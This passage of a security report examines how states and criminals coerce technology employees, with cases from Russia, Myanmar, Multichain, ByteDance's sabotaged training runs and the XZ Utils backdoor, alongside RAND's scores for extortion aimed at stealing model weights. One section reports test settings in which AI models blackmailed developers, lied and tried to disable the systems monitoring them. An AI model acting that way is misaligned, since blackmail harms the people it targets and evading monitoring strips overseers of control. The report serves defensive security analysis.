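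The pressure rose sharply on 16 September, the day before the three-day parliamentary election began. Roskomnadzor threatened both companies with large fines. Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021) reports that their representatives attended a meeting of a commission of the upper house but couldn't say whether they would remove the app. Vasily Piskarev, the head of a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said that the companies' staff could face criminal charges (Fortune (2021)). Both companies removed the app on 17 September.

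The private threats were more specific. The New York Times reported, according to Meduza, that the authorities had named individual Google employees in Russia. An AFP source cited by RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, said Apple's staff had faced "bullying tactics and threats of arrest". Armed men reportedly spent several hours in Google's Moscow office that week, according to *Google Stays Silent on Russia's Growing Internet Threats* (Bergen, 2021).

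In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to take down Navalny's Smart Voting app or go to prison. AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps* recounts that Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name. The agents still found her, according to iMore's *Apple pulled Navalny Smart Voting app after Russian FSB agent visit*.

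These last two articles retell the Post's story, as does Business Insider's *Putin's agents reportedly threatened a top Google executive in Moscow* (2022), so together they count as one source. But several news organisations had their own sources for threats against staff, and Piskarev publicly threatened employees. Neither company responded to reporters' questions at the time. The Kremlin's spokesman called the removal "compliance with legal requirements", and the fines may have played a part. But the threats to staff were probably decisive, because the companies had ignored a legal order for four weeks and gave in about a day after officials began to talk openly of prosecuting their employees.

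None of the reports says that the executive could have removed the app herself, but the agents didn't need her to. They were using her to put pressure on Google's headquarters in California, much as the Tonbridge robbers used the depot manager's wife and child to control him. Even if a company keeps all sensitive access out of a country, the government can still threaten its employees there.

The damage from giving in was limited because the app remained available outside Russia and the companies could restore it to their Russian stores later. A company that handed over model weights could not confine their use to one country or take them back.

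### The detention of Multichain's chief executive

Multichain's service, known as a bridge, locked up a customer's coins on one blockchain and issued matching tokens on another. The tokens had value only because the locked coins backed them, so customers had to trust whoever could unlock the coins.

*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a Singapore High Court judgment, sets out the claim by the Fantom Foundation, a Multichain customer, that Multichain assured customers nobody could make transfers alone. Multichain used multi-party computation, in which several servers each hold part of a key and sign transfers together without assembling the whole key.

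On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. Multichain said in a statement republished by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that its staff then learned that the operators of its signing servers had lost access to them. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could open. The police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys (The Block).

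His sister gave the team access to his home computer, and they used the login details stored on it to try to keep the service going. On 6 and 7 July about $130 million left the bridge in what Multichain called an abnormal transfer by an unknown party. About $107 million more was moved on 9 and 10 July. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that chronicles cryptocurrency failures, Multichain said the sister had made these later transfers to try to save what remained. The Chinese authorities then detained her as well.

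Nobody has publicly established who made the first transfer. Michael Kong of the Fantom Foundation told DL News it was conceivable that someone in a police force had targeted Zhaojun for his money. Kong isn't neutral, because the Foundation says its network bore about a third of the losses. Others suspect an inside job, and an outside hacker could also have been responsible.

The court case doesn't settle the question, because the judge expressly made no finding on whether Multichain's companies were involved in the loss. He awarded Fantom about $2.2 million, but the companies never defended the claim, so the facts came mainly from Fantom.

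The US Justice Department obtained a warrant that froze three wallets holding stolen stablecoins, but later told the coins' issuer that it would lift the warrant because it couldn't identify the hackers. In October 2025 a New York judge kept the wallets frozen so that Multichain's liquidators could try to recover the $63 million in them, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

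It is also unclear whether the police forced Zhaojun to reveal anything. They had his devices and recovery phrases, so they may not have needed to. Multichain's failure is therefore good evidence of what an arrest can do to a company that depends on one person, but it doesn't prove that a state coerced someone for their keys. Even the account of the servers comes from Multichain, which had an obvious reason to blame Zhaojun while he couldn't reply.

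Almost seven weeks passed between the arrest and the first large transfer. If the sister could move $107 million in July, somebody could perhaps have moved the coins to safety in June. It is unclear from Multichain's account why nobody did.

### Myanmar's data centres and the exit ban

When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and cut internet cables. Employees at three companies showed Reuters photographs of the severed cables (*How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector*, 2021). One source said that when staff at one centre resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to frighten them. A New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald also describes soldiers ordering technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and cutting some wires without knowing what they were for.

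RAND gives the soldiers' raids in Myanmar as an example of a military takeover, the most extreme physical attack on its list. It expects such an attack to be enormously costly and to provoke retaliation. That should deter a foreign army, but these soldiers were raiding buildings in their own country.

An egress limit on a network wouldn't stop soldiers from carrying the disks out of the building. But if the disks were encrypted, the soldiers would need someone to decrypt them, and any employee on site who could do so would be in danger.

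The coercion that followed was quieter and lasted more than a year. It is best documented for Telenor, a Norwegian company with 18 million mobile customers in Myanmar. The authorities wanted operators to install equipment that would let the state listen to calls and read messages without the operators' help. In mid-June 2021, a confidential order barred senior telecoms executives, foreign and local, from leaving the country without permission. A week later, a second letter gave companies until 5 July to get the equipment fully working. Reuters (2021) reported on both documents based on one source, without having seen either.

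Telenor later confirmed the restriction. In *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data*, published in February 2022, the head of its Asian business wrote that a minister had confirmed that Telenor's leaders couldn't leave Myanmar without official approval while the authorities were considering the company's request to sell its business there. A few days later, Telenor said it had got several employees out but that the authorities were refusing to let others go, including a Norwegian citizen.

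An exit ban is easier for a government to impose than an arrest. It requires no charge or prison cell, attracts less attention, and can last as long as the government wants something from the company. A government that restricts travel by its AI researchers may mainly want to stop foreign companies from hiring them, but the restriction also keeps them within reach of its police.

### What Telenor gave up

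The Norwegian National Contact Point is a government body that hears complaints against companies under international guidelines on responsible business. Its findings aren't legally binding. Its *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) found that after the coup Telenor met every request from the junta for historical customer data. According to the broadcaster NRK, the data covered about 1,300 customers.

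Campaigners had asked Telenor to delete its records. Telenor replied that this would take a long time, that the army would probably notice before it was finished, and that the employees involved could face execution. Telenor had also installed and tested the interception equipment but never switched it on. It admitted that it would probably have done so if anyone had threatened its staff.

The contact point accepted that Telenor had to protect its employees, but criticised it for always putting them ahead of its customers, some of whom risked arrest because of the data. Telenor rejects the criticism and says that an employer can't give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk.

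Telenor's reply is hard to fault for the period after the coup. Ordering a technician in Yangon to delete records that soldiers wanted would have risked the technician's life to protect someone else's, and the managers giving the order would have been safe in Oslo. The stronger criticism is that in the years before the coup, Telenor had no exit plan and hadn't considered full military rule, although the army had never really given up control. In January 2021 a consultancy told Telenor that the authorities' demands had become more severe over the previous year, but the coup came before Telenor could act on the advice.

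An AI company that kept copies of a model in a country that was becoming more dangerous would face the same problem. Removing the copies early might be a routine technical job, but after a coup, the person who removed them could be killed for it.

### Pressure through relatives

A government can sometimes coerce an employee who lives safely abroad by threatening relatives within its reach. RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. It also cites reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles and other people around the world on an unparalleled scale. Herbig's study of American spies describes similar coercion by communist governments in Eastern Europe during the Cold War.

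Such a threat can be much harder for an employer to notice than a tiger kidnapping, because nobody has to disappear. A police officer can visit an employee's parents and suggest that they call their child, and the employee can go to work as usual for months. The employer can't send anyone to protect the parents, and the employee may reasonably fear that reporting the threat will make things worse for the parents.

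Evidence that states pressure exiles doesn't show how often they pressure technical staff. An exile can usually satisfy the government by keeping quiet, whereas an engineer would have to steal from an employer, risk prison and get past whatever controls the company has. The Ukrainian officers are a closer comparison because they had access to secrets, but RAND mentions their case only briefly and as an accusation.

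The table sets out how strong the evidence is for each kind of pressure.

| What the state did | People affected | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened arrest | Google and Apple staff in Moscow, 2021 | Strong: a public threat by a lawmaker and several news organisations' anonymous sources |
| Used armed force | Data-centre staff in Myanmar, 2021 | Strong for the raids, thinner for staff held at gunpoint |
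| Banned departure | Telecoms executives in Myanmar, 2021–22 | Strong: Telenor confirmed it for its own staff |
| Seized devices | Multichain's chief executive, 2023 | Moderate: Multichain's own statement |
| Threatened relatives | Ukrainian intelligence officers | Weak: an accusation that RAND cites |

The Russian authorities wanted an app removed, and Myanmar's army wanted to watch and silence its opponents. None of these governments was after model weights, so it is an inference, though a small one, that a state would use the same methods to get a frontier model. These governments were willing to threaten technology companies' staff for less valuable things.

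### Keeping authority out of exposed offices

The simplest precaution is to give no sensitive access to staff in countries where the government might threaten them. An engineer who can't open the weights can't copy them under threat. The government may still threaten staff openly to put pressure on headquarters, as happened to Google in Moscow. Executives at headquarters are better placed to decide than the threatened employee because they can consult lawyers and diplomats without being in danger themselves, though Google still gave in.

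Local staff may be better protected if headquarters can't lawfully agree to a government's demands. The Norwegian contact point notes that Telenor's interception software needed updates to work and that sanctions ruled them out. Threatening a local technician couldn't make a foreign supplier send an update it was forbidden to send. A legal ban on exporting model weights might similarly protect an AI company's overseas staff by making the company's refusal more believable. But a government might still not believe the refusal, or might jail someone in the hope that the law would change. Telenor evidently didn't see sanctions as a complete barrier, since it thought threats to its staff would probably have got the equipment switched on.

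The same precaution is harder to apply to relatives, because a company can choose where to open an office but not where its employees' families live. Refusing to hire people with family in certain countries would be unfair to many who have never been threatened. It is better to limit what any single employee can do, wherever their relatives are.

### Revoking access during travel

A company can suspend an employee's access before a trip to a risky country and lend them a laptop with nothing important on it. Border officers who search the laptop will then find little, and a password for the employee's work account won't let them in. This is inexpensive, and it also protects the employee if they can show that their access is suspended.

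As with password resets, the company should restore access only after meeting the traveller in person, because otherwise the police can make them call the help desk and ask for it. Interrogators could still ask about research the traveller remembers, or let them go home with instructions to copy something later and an implied threat against their relatives.

A company should also be able to suspend access when an employee disappears without warning. Police had taken Zhaojun nine days before Multichain told the public that it couldn't contact him. That is a long time to leave an important account open, but closing his might have shut down the whole service, because nobody else controlled the servers. A company can lock out a detained executive quickly only if other people, preferably in another country, can run its systems without that executive.

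### Moving staff before a crisis

Google moved its executive to a hotel room under another name after agents had visited her, but she was still in Moscow, where this gave her little protection from the security services. Telenor began planning how to leave Myanmar only after the coup, and the authorities then stopped some of its staff from leaving the country.

Both companies would have had to act earlier, when the danger was less certain and moving people would have looked like an overreaction. In lessons published in 2023, Telenor suggested discussing evacuation and a responsible exit before entering a new market, but said it wasn't clear how much difference this would have made in Myanmar. Evacuating everyone would have been difficult because Telenor had 734 employees based in the country, most of whom presumably had homes and families there. A plan that evacuated only foreign managers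 would have left local technicians to deal with the soldiers.

An AI company's problem should be smaller if only a few people in an office have access that matters. It could move those people, with their immediate families if they wish, and then remove the office's access. A state could still hold the remaining employees hostage, so the company would also need to decide in advance what it would concede for their release.

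### When the home government is the coercer

Most of these measures depend on a safe headquarters in another country. RAND largely assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, but warns that companies will find it much harder to secure them if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. The company's executives, data centres and employees' families may then all be within reach of the same police force.

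Registering a company abroad doesn't stop a state from detaining staff who are within its borders. Multichain's main company was in Singapore, but Zhaojun was at home in China when the police came for him.

Basing some approvers in another country is more useful, because officials would then need the cooperation of someone they couldn't arrest. But the officials could still threaten executives at home until the foreign approvers agreed, order the company to change its rules, or seize the machines. Myanmar's authorities told operators they couldn't refuse to install the interception equipment, and warned executives who protested that their companies could lose their licences.

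A company also shouldn't be able to ignore every demand from its own government. Regulators may have good reasons to inspect a dangerous model, and a company that designed its controls to defeat lawful inspection would be hard to hold to account. A more reasonable aim is to stop officials from secretly obtaining a copy through one frightened employee. If several people are needed to release a copy, one of them may be able to challenge the order in court or tell the public.

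That helps only where courts are independent and people can speak without fear. For the first two weeks after the coup in Myanmar, Telenor published the orders it received from the new rulers. It stopped on 14 February 2021 because publishing them had become too dangerous for its staff.

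## Theft of model weights by a coerced employee

No one is publicly known to have threatened an employee of a frontier AI company into copying model weights. Estimates of how well such a threat would work therefore rely on expert judgement and on comparisons with banks, cryptocurrency owners and embassies. To make those comparisons, we need to know which employees of an AI company have access comparable to that of the Belfast keyholders, and how stealing model weights differs from stealing cash from a vault.

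### What each employee could do alone

RAND considers five settings in which a company must protect a model: training it, doing research on it, using it internally, offering it to the public over the internet, and letting another organisation run it on its own premises. Different people work in each setting, so key personnel include many who aren't AI researchers.

| Role | With weak controls, one person could | With strong controls, that person would also need |
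|---|---|---|
| Researcher or engineer who works directly with weights | Copy the files | Several people's approval for a full copy |
| Administrator of keys or accounts | Give themselves or someone else access | A second administrator's approval |
| Member of the security team | Dismiss an alert or alter a log | Silence from colleagues who see the same alerts |
| Executive | Order staff to make an exception | Agreement from a security team that is free to refuse |
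| Cloud or data-centre worker | Reach the machines and remove disks | Someone else to decrypt the data |

Most staff who use a model don't need to be able to copy it. RAND recommends software that lets them work with the model but makes it hard to extract the weights. A gang could force an engineer with only this access to run the model, but would struggle to get a copy.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should keep direct access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Restricted software makes the choice easier because it lets people work on a model without being able to copy it.

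Like the help-desk technicians whom Octo Tempest called, an administrator who has never opened a weight file may still be able to give someone else access. A threatened member of the security team probably can't take the weights, but can give a thief more time by ignoring a security alert. RAND's stricter benchmarks include hardware protection for monitoring logs, which would at least preserve the evidence.

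Executives may have no technical access, but staff tend to do what they ask, as the control-room operator at Tonbridge did when he let in his manager. A coerced executive would need a believable reason to request an exception, such as a serious outage. RAND recommends giving the security team enough authority to resist pressure from the rest of the company, and its strictest benchmark puts security well ahead of keeping the service running.

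Data-centre workers have physical access to the machines, and ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, so even someone who controls the machine shouldn't be able to read it. Experts in RAND's 2024 study overwhelmingly supported this approach, although it wasn't ready for production use at the time.

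### How weights differ from cash and cryptocurrency

| | Banknotes | Cryptocurrency | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner still have the asset? | No | No | Yes |
| How does the owner find out? | The vault is empty | The ledger shows the transfer | Perhaps only through monitoring |
| Can anyone cancel or freeze it? | Sometimes, if the bank issued the notes | Sometimes, if it passes through a company that can freeze it | No |
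| What does the thief need to profit from it? | Ways to spend or launder it | Ways to convert it | Computing power and expertise, or a buyer |

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. This gives a coercer a strong reason to keep the employee quiet. If nobody discovers the theft, the coercer can threaten to reveal it unless the employee also copies the next model, much as the KGB could use Vassall's first betrayals to get more papers from him.

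The company also can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them, as the Northern Bank tried to do with its stolen notes by issuing new ones. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked and couldn't be recalled. It cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral, a French AI company, and doesn't suggest that coercion played a part in either leak.

Stolen weights are harder to profit from than stolen money. A thief needs expensive processors and people who can run the model, or a buyer who has both. A gang could instead demand a ransom for not publishing the model, as ransomware gangs do with stolen data, but the company couldn't check that the gang had deleted every copy.

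The stolen model also loses value as the rest of the field catches up, so it is worth most in its first months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

These difficulties should put off many of the gangs that kidnap cryptocurrency owners. They matter less to a government with its own data centres, which doesn't need to sell the weights. A government could also use a gang to make the threats. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a building at almost no risk to themselves. Hiring them to threaten an employee could carry as little risk, and the employee might never learn who was behind it.

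### RAND's scores for extortion

RAND's 2024 study scored 38 ways of attacking a company to steal its model weights, including extortion, RAND's word for coercion. The scores are expert judgements and don't come from counting past thefts.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and existing access. They asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each attack, showed them draft scores, and held workshops where they could argue about the results. RAND gives extortion these scores:

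| Class | Approximate resources | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | 4 | 60–80% |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 | 60–80% |
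| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | More than 80% |

The 4 for crime syndicates means a 60 to 80 percent chance that the attack succeeds, and RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The chance of stealing a frontier model can therefore be lower. If extortion had a 70 percent chance of working and the remaining steps together had a 30 percent chance, the whole theft would have a 21 percent chance of succeeding.

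The scores are also for an average technology company with only basic, widely available defences, so they don't measure how often extortion would work against a company that requires several approvals for each copy of the weights. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class, so it probably overstates a typical attacker's chances.

An attack with a score of 1 is still possible. If ten amateurs tried independently and each had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time.

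The low score for lone professionals seems inconsistent with RAND's remark that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. Octo Tempest had more people and better tools than one OC2 attacker, but any one of its callers could make a threat. RAND doesn't explain the score, but the experts may have thought that a lone attacker would struggle to find the right employee or to use whatever access the employee gave up.

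### How much weight the scores can bear

RAND's report lists 32 interviewees, although its conclusion gives 31. They included 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and 12 information-security experts from government and industry, but only two specialists in insider threats. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The researchers settled on a rough average, which they call a "center of mass" of opinion.

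Opinions varied widely on human intelligence, the category that includes extortion, but the table gives only one number for each class of attacker. Neither of RAND's real-world examples of extortion, from Ukraine and China, involves a technology company.

RAND's scores are best read as informed guesses that organised criminals could often frighten an employee into helping them. Evidence from cryptocurrency cases is inconclusive. Ordekian and colleagues found that attackers got what they wanted in 71 percent of the reported cases with a known outcome, which is within RAND's range for crime syndicates, but Chainalysis put the success rate in the first half of 2026 at 26 percent. Most victims in both datasets also owned what the attackers wanted, unlike an employee coerced into stealing model weights.

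Comparing scores within the study is safer than relying on any single score, because the same assumptions apply to all the attacks. For crime syndicates, bribery and extortion both score 4, deceiving employees scores 5, and an armed break-in scores 1. The experts apparently thought that criminals would find it much easier to use an employee than to force their way in, and that threats would work about as well as bribes.

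### Whether RAND protects staff too late

RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to resist the class of attacker with the same number. SL2 is meant to resist professional opportunists. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 is meant to resist insiders and crime syndicates.

RAND starts from the rule that defences against an attack should begin at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Extortion first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it should begin at SL3. Yet RAND's overview lists "proactive protection of executives and individuals handling sensitive materials" only at SL5.

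This gap is smaller for the weights than it looks. SL3 already includes multi-party authorization, restricted software for working with the weights, an insider-threat programme and a way for staff to report security risks. These measures make a threatened employee less useful to a coercer, and they are probably a better first purchase than bodyguards. Protecting 20 people and their families around the clock would be very expensive and would still leave out anyone the company hadn't realised was important. RAND also says it adjusted the levels through repeated discussions with experts rather than applying its rule mechanically.

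A second approver may stop a kidnapper from getting the weights, but the kidnapper could still hurt the first approver, as the killing of the couple in the United Arab Emirates suggests.

The order of the levels makes this worse, because RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A company that followed this advice strictly would protect its staff last, after rebuilding its data centres and waiting for new hardware, although guarding people requires no new technology. It makes more sense to start some protection of staff at SL3, where the threat begins according to RAND's own scores.

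RAND doesn't present the levels as a complete standard, which leaves companies free to do this. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Threatening researchers for what they know

Securing a company's model weights does not protect the valuable knowledge its researchers have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For their study, published in July 2026, they consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025.

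The participants rated human intelligence, or getting information through people, as the highest-priority category of threat. The category includes extortion, bribery, seduction, planted job candidates and former employees, but the study illustrates the finding with employees who say too much in casual conversations, conference talks and social settings. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the experts worried about attackers getting information through people, but much weaker evidence that they expected attackers to use threats. The study also isn't fully independent of the 2024 study, since it uses an adapted version of the same method and the two share two authors.

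A coercer who gets the weights can use the model immediately. A research insight may be worth more in the long run because it can improve several generations of models, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

Information obtained by threats is also harder to check than stolen weights. A thief can test stolen weights by running the model, but a frightened researcher can leave out a step or describe a method that the company has abandoned, and the coercer might not find out until an expensive training run had failed. A government holding someone for months could check the answers against other sources, but a gang with one night probably couldn't.

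Once a former employee's access is cancelled, they can no longer copy the weights, so a coercer has little reason to threaten them for a model. But they may still remember how the company trained it. The experts rated attacks involving former employees as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know a complete method. Nobody can force an employee to reveal something they never learned. But the researchers warn that the company's own AI tools can undermine this, because a coding assistant with broad access might show employees material from projects they aren't authorised to see. A coerced employee might then obtain much more than their own permissions allow.

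### Insider cases at AI and technology companies

In March 2024 a US federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* says that Ding was secretly working for two China-based technology companies at the time of the alleged theft.

In 2026 another grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers on charges including obstruction of justice and conspiracy to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The Justice Department alleges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that the engineers sent confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran.

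On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security cameras had recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI added a camera inside the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Police arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

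OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have planned to do with any recordings. RAND points out that eavesdropping can provide material for extortion as well as passwords and keys, but nobody has publicly accused him of planning to blackmail anyone.

Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors say he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their newborn son, and that the Saudi government originally paid for the wife's and son's tickets. They also say a member of the Saudi military later booked the wife and son on another flight.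 Alfozan's lawyers say this man is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem.

A judge first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was over.

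None of these cases appears to involve stolen weights, and no public account of them suggests that anyone threatened the accused. The lack of reported threats is some evidence against coercion, because a defendant who had acted under threat would usually have a strong reason to say so in court. That reason would be weaker if the people making the threats could still reach the defendant's relatives. A willing agent, a threatened employee and an innocent person with family abroad might all have contacts with a foreign government, so such contacts don't settle the question.

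We also can't tell from four or five defendants how common coercion is. Companies may deal with some insiders quietly, and a successful theft of weights might go unprosecuted because nobody noticed it.

### Violence against AI companies' staff

On 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive and set a gate on fire. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that less than an hour later he went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. This is the clearest recent case of violence against an AI company's staff, but it wasn't an attempt to steal anything.

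According to the criminal complaint, the man hit the building's glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to kill anyone inside. Fortune (2026) reports that police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document threatening the chief executive. The local broadcaster 2News, citing court documents, reported that he opposed AI and had a list of other AI executives. State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and other offences, and he also faced federal charges.

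He didn't ask for access to anything, so the attack isn't evidence that anyone is coercing staff to gain access to models. But it shows that one person with very few resources could find and attack a senior executive's home. RAND's lowest class of attacker has a budget of $1,000, and a petrol bomb costs far less. Leaving staff protection until SL5 might be reasonable if its only purpose were to prevent weight theft, but people who want to stop AI development may attack staff who have no access to weights.

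The attack could also make later threats more effective, because a caller who threatens an AI company's employee at home can now cite a real case. The FBI's warning about violence for hire similarly made threats to IT staff easier to believe.

### AI models that blackmail people

AI models have also blackmailed developers or users in research settings. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites several examples, including tests that Anthropic published in 2025. It argues that government agencies should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as possible insider threats, because a model could misuse that access much as an employee could.

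These were simulations, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that models that misbehave in tests designed to provoke them may not do so in real use. They mention occasional odd behaviour outside the laboratory but describe no real case in which a model blackmailed an employee for access to weights.

A model that tried to steal weights by coercing an employee would need leverage over someone with access, as any other coercer would. An AI agent that reads a company's email might already know an employee's secrets and which systems that employee can open. If the agent could reach the weights itself, it would not need to threaten anyone, so blackmail would matter mainly where the company had reserved some action for humans. Requiring several people to approve that action would obstruct a model in the same way that it would obstruct a kidnapper.

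A company can record what a blackmailing model writes and check its messages before they reach anyone, but it can't listen to a gang's call to an employee's home. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, done continuously, along with tests before deployment and controls that still work if monitoring fails. Monitoring might well fail, because some models in their examples also lied or tried to disable the systems monitoring them.

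## Sabotage of model training by a coerced employee

A coerced employee could sabotage a model in training by wasting the training run, making the finished model worse, or giving it a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances.

| Aim | Parts of the pipeline involved | How the company might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Waste or destroy a run | Machines, shared training software, saved checkpoints | Training stops or visibly goes wrong, usually soon |
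| Degrade the model | Training data, settings and code | Test scores disappoint, perhaps weeks later |
| Add hidden behaviour | Training data and the code that selects it | Perhaps never, because ordinary tests don't set it off |

Wasted training runs would be enough for a rival who only wants to slow the company down. An intelligence service would gain more from hidden behaviour, because the company would then deliver the altered model to its customers. Degrading a model is harder to benefit from, since a company can compare each model with the last and hold back one that is clearly worse. But the company could blame a disappointing model on bad luck in research for much longer than it could a crash.

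### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented sabotage of AI training was by an intern in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. He isn't known to have been coerced, and neither he, the company nor his former colleagues have suggested that anyone threatened him.

The case became public that October through posts on Chinese social media, which claimed that an intern had disrupted training on 8,000 processors and caused losses of up to $10 million. As Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with model training. It called the rumoured figures seriously exaggerated and said he had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. (The article's full headline gives the $10 million as a fact, but the figure comes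 from the posts.)

An internal notice in November said the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology.

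In October 2026 the former intern, Tian Keyu, told his side on a podcast, and several former colleagues circulated a statement that contradicted him. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares the accounts:

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July |
| Motive | Unhappy with the team's allocation of resources | Stopping another intern who shut down colleagues' programs | Short of computing power for his own project |
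| Method | Wrote and altered code | Used a program to stall or stop the other intern's work | Altered shared training software so that the damage looked like random faults |
| Target | A research project | One intern's experiments | Two projects, including a video model |

ByteDance, Tian and the colleagues all had reasons to slant their accounts. ByteDance wanted to reassure the public in October and to win damages in November, and Tian had just raised almost $30 million for a new company. The colleagues say they lost months of work, and no court has ruled on their allegations. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the online profiles of the named colleagues and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. They therefore probably saw the disruption, but that doesn't prove their account of who caused all of it.

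According to the colleagues, training of the video model at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for more than two or three hours. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. The colleagues also say that Tian attended troubleshooting meetings and was in the group chat where they discussed the faults, so he could learn what they suspected and change his methods. A coerced engineer could easily end up in the same position, because a team with a broken training run will ask everyone who understands it to help.

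On 30 July a colleague found altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team set the matter aside for the day. The next day another colleague found files in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training, and ByteDance's security staff intervened. The login records were very useful once somebody knew which machine to check, but according to the colleagues, finding that machine took more than four months.

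The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, about 6 percent of the damages ByteDance had sought, and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the court awarded little or nothing for the wasted computing time.

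### Pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils

Tian already had the access he used. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor had to spend more than two years getting it.

XZ Utils is a free data compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next year other accounts, which the same attacker probably controlled, complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and urged him to share control. The maintainer replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually let Jia Tan approve changes and publish new versions.

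In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed in March that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. He looked for the cause and found the backdoor before most servers had installed it.

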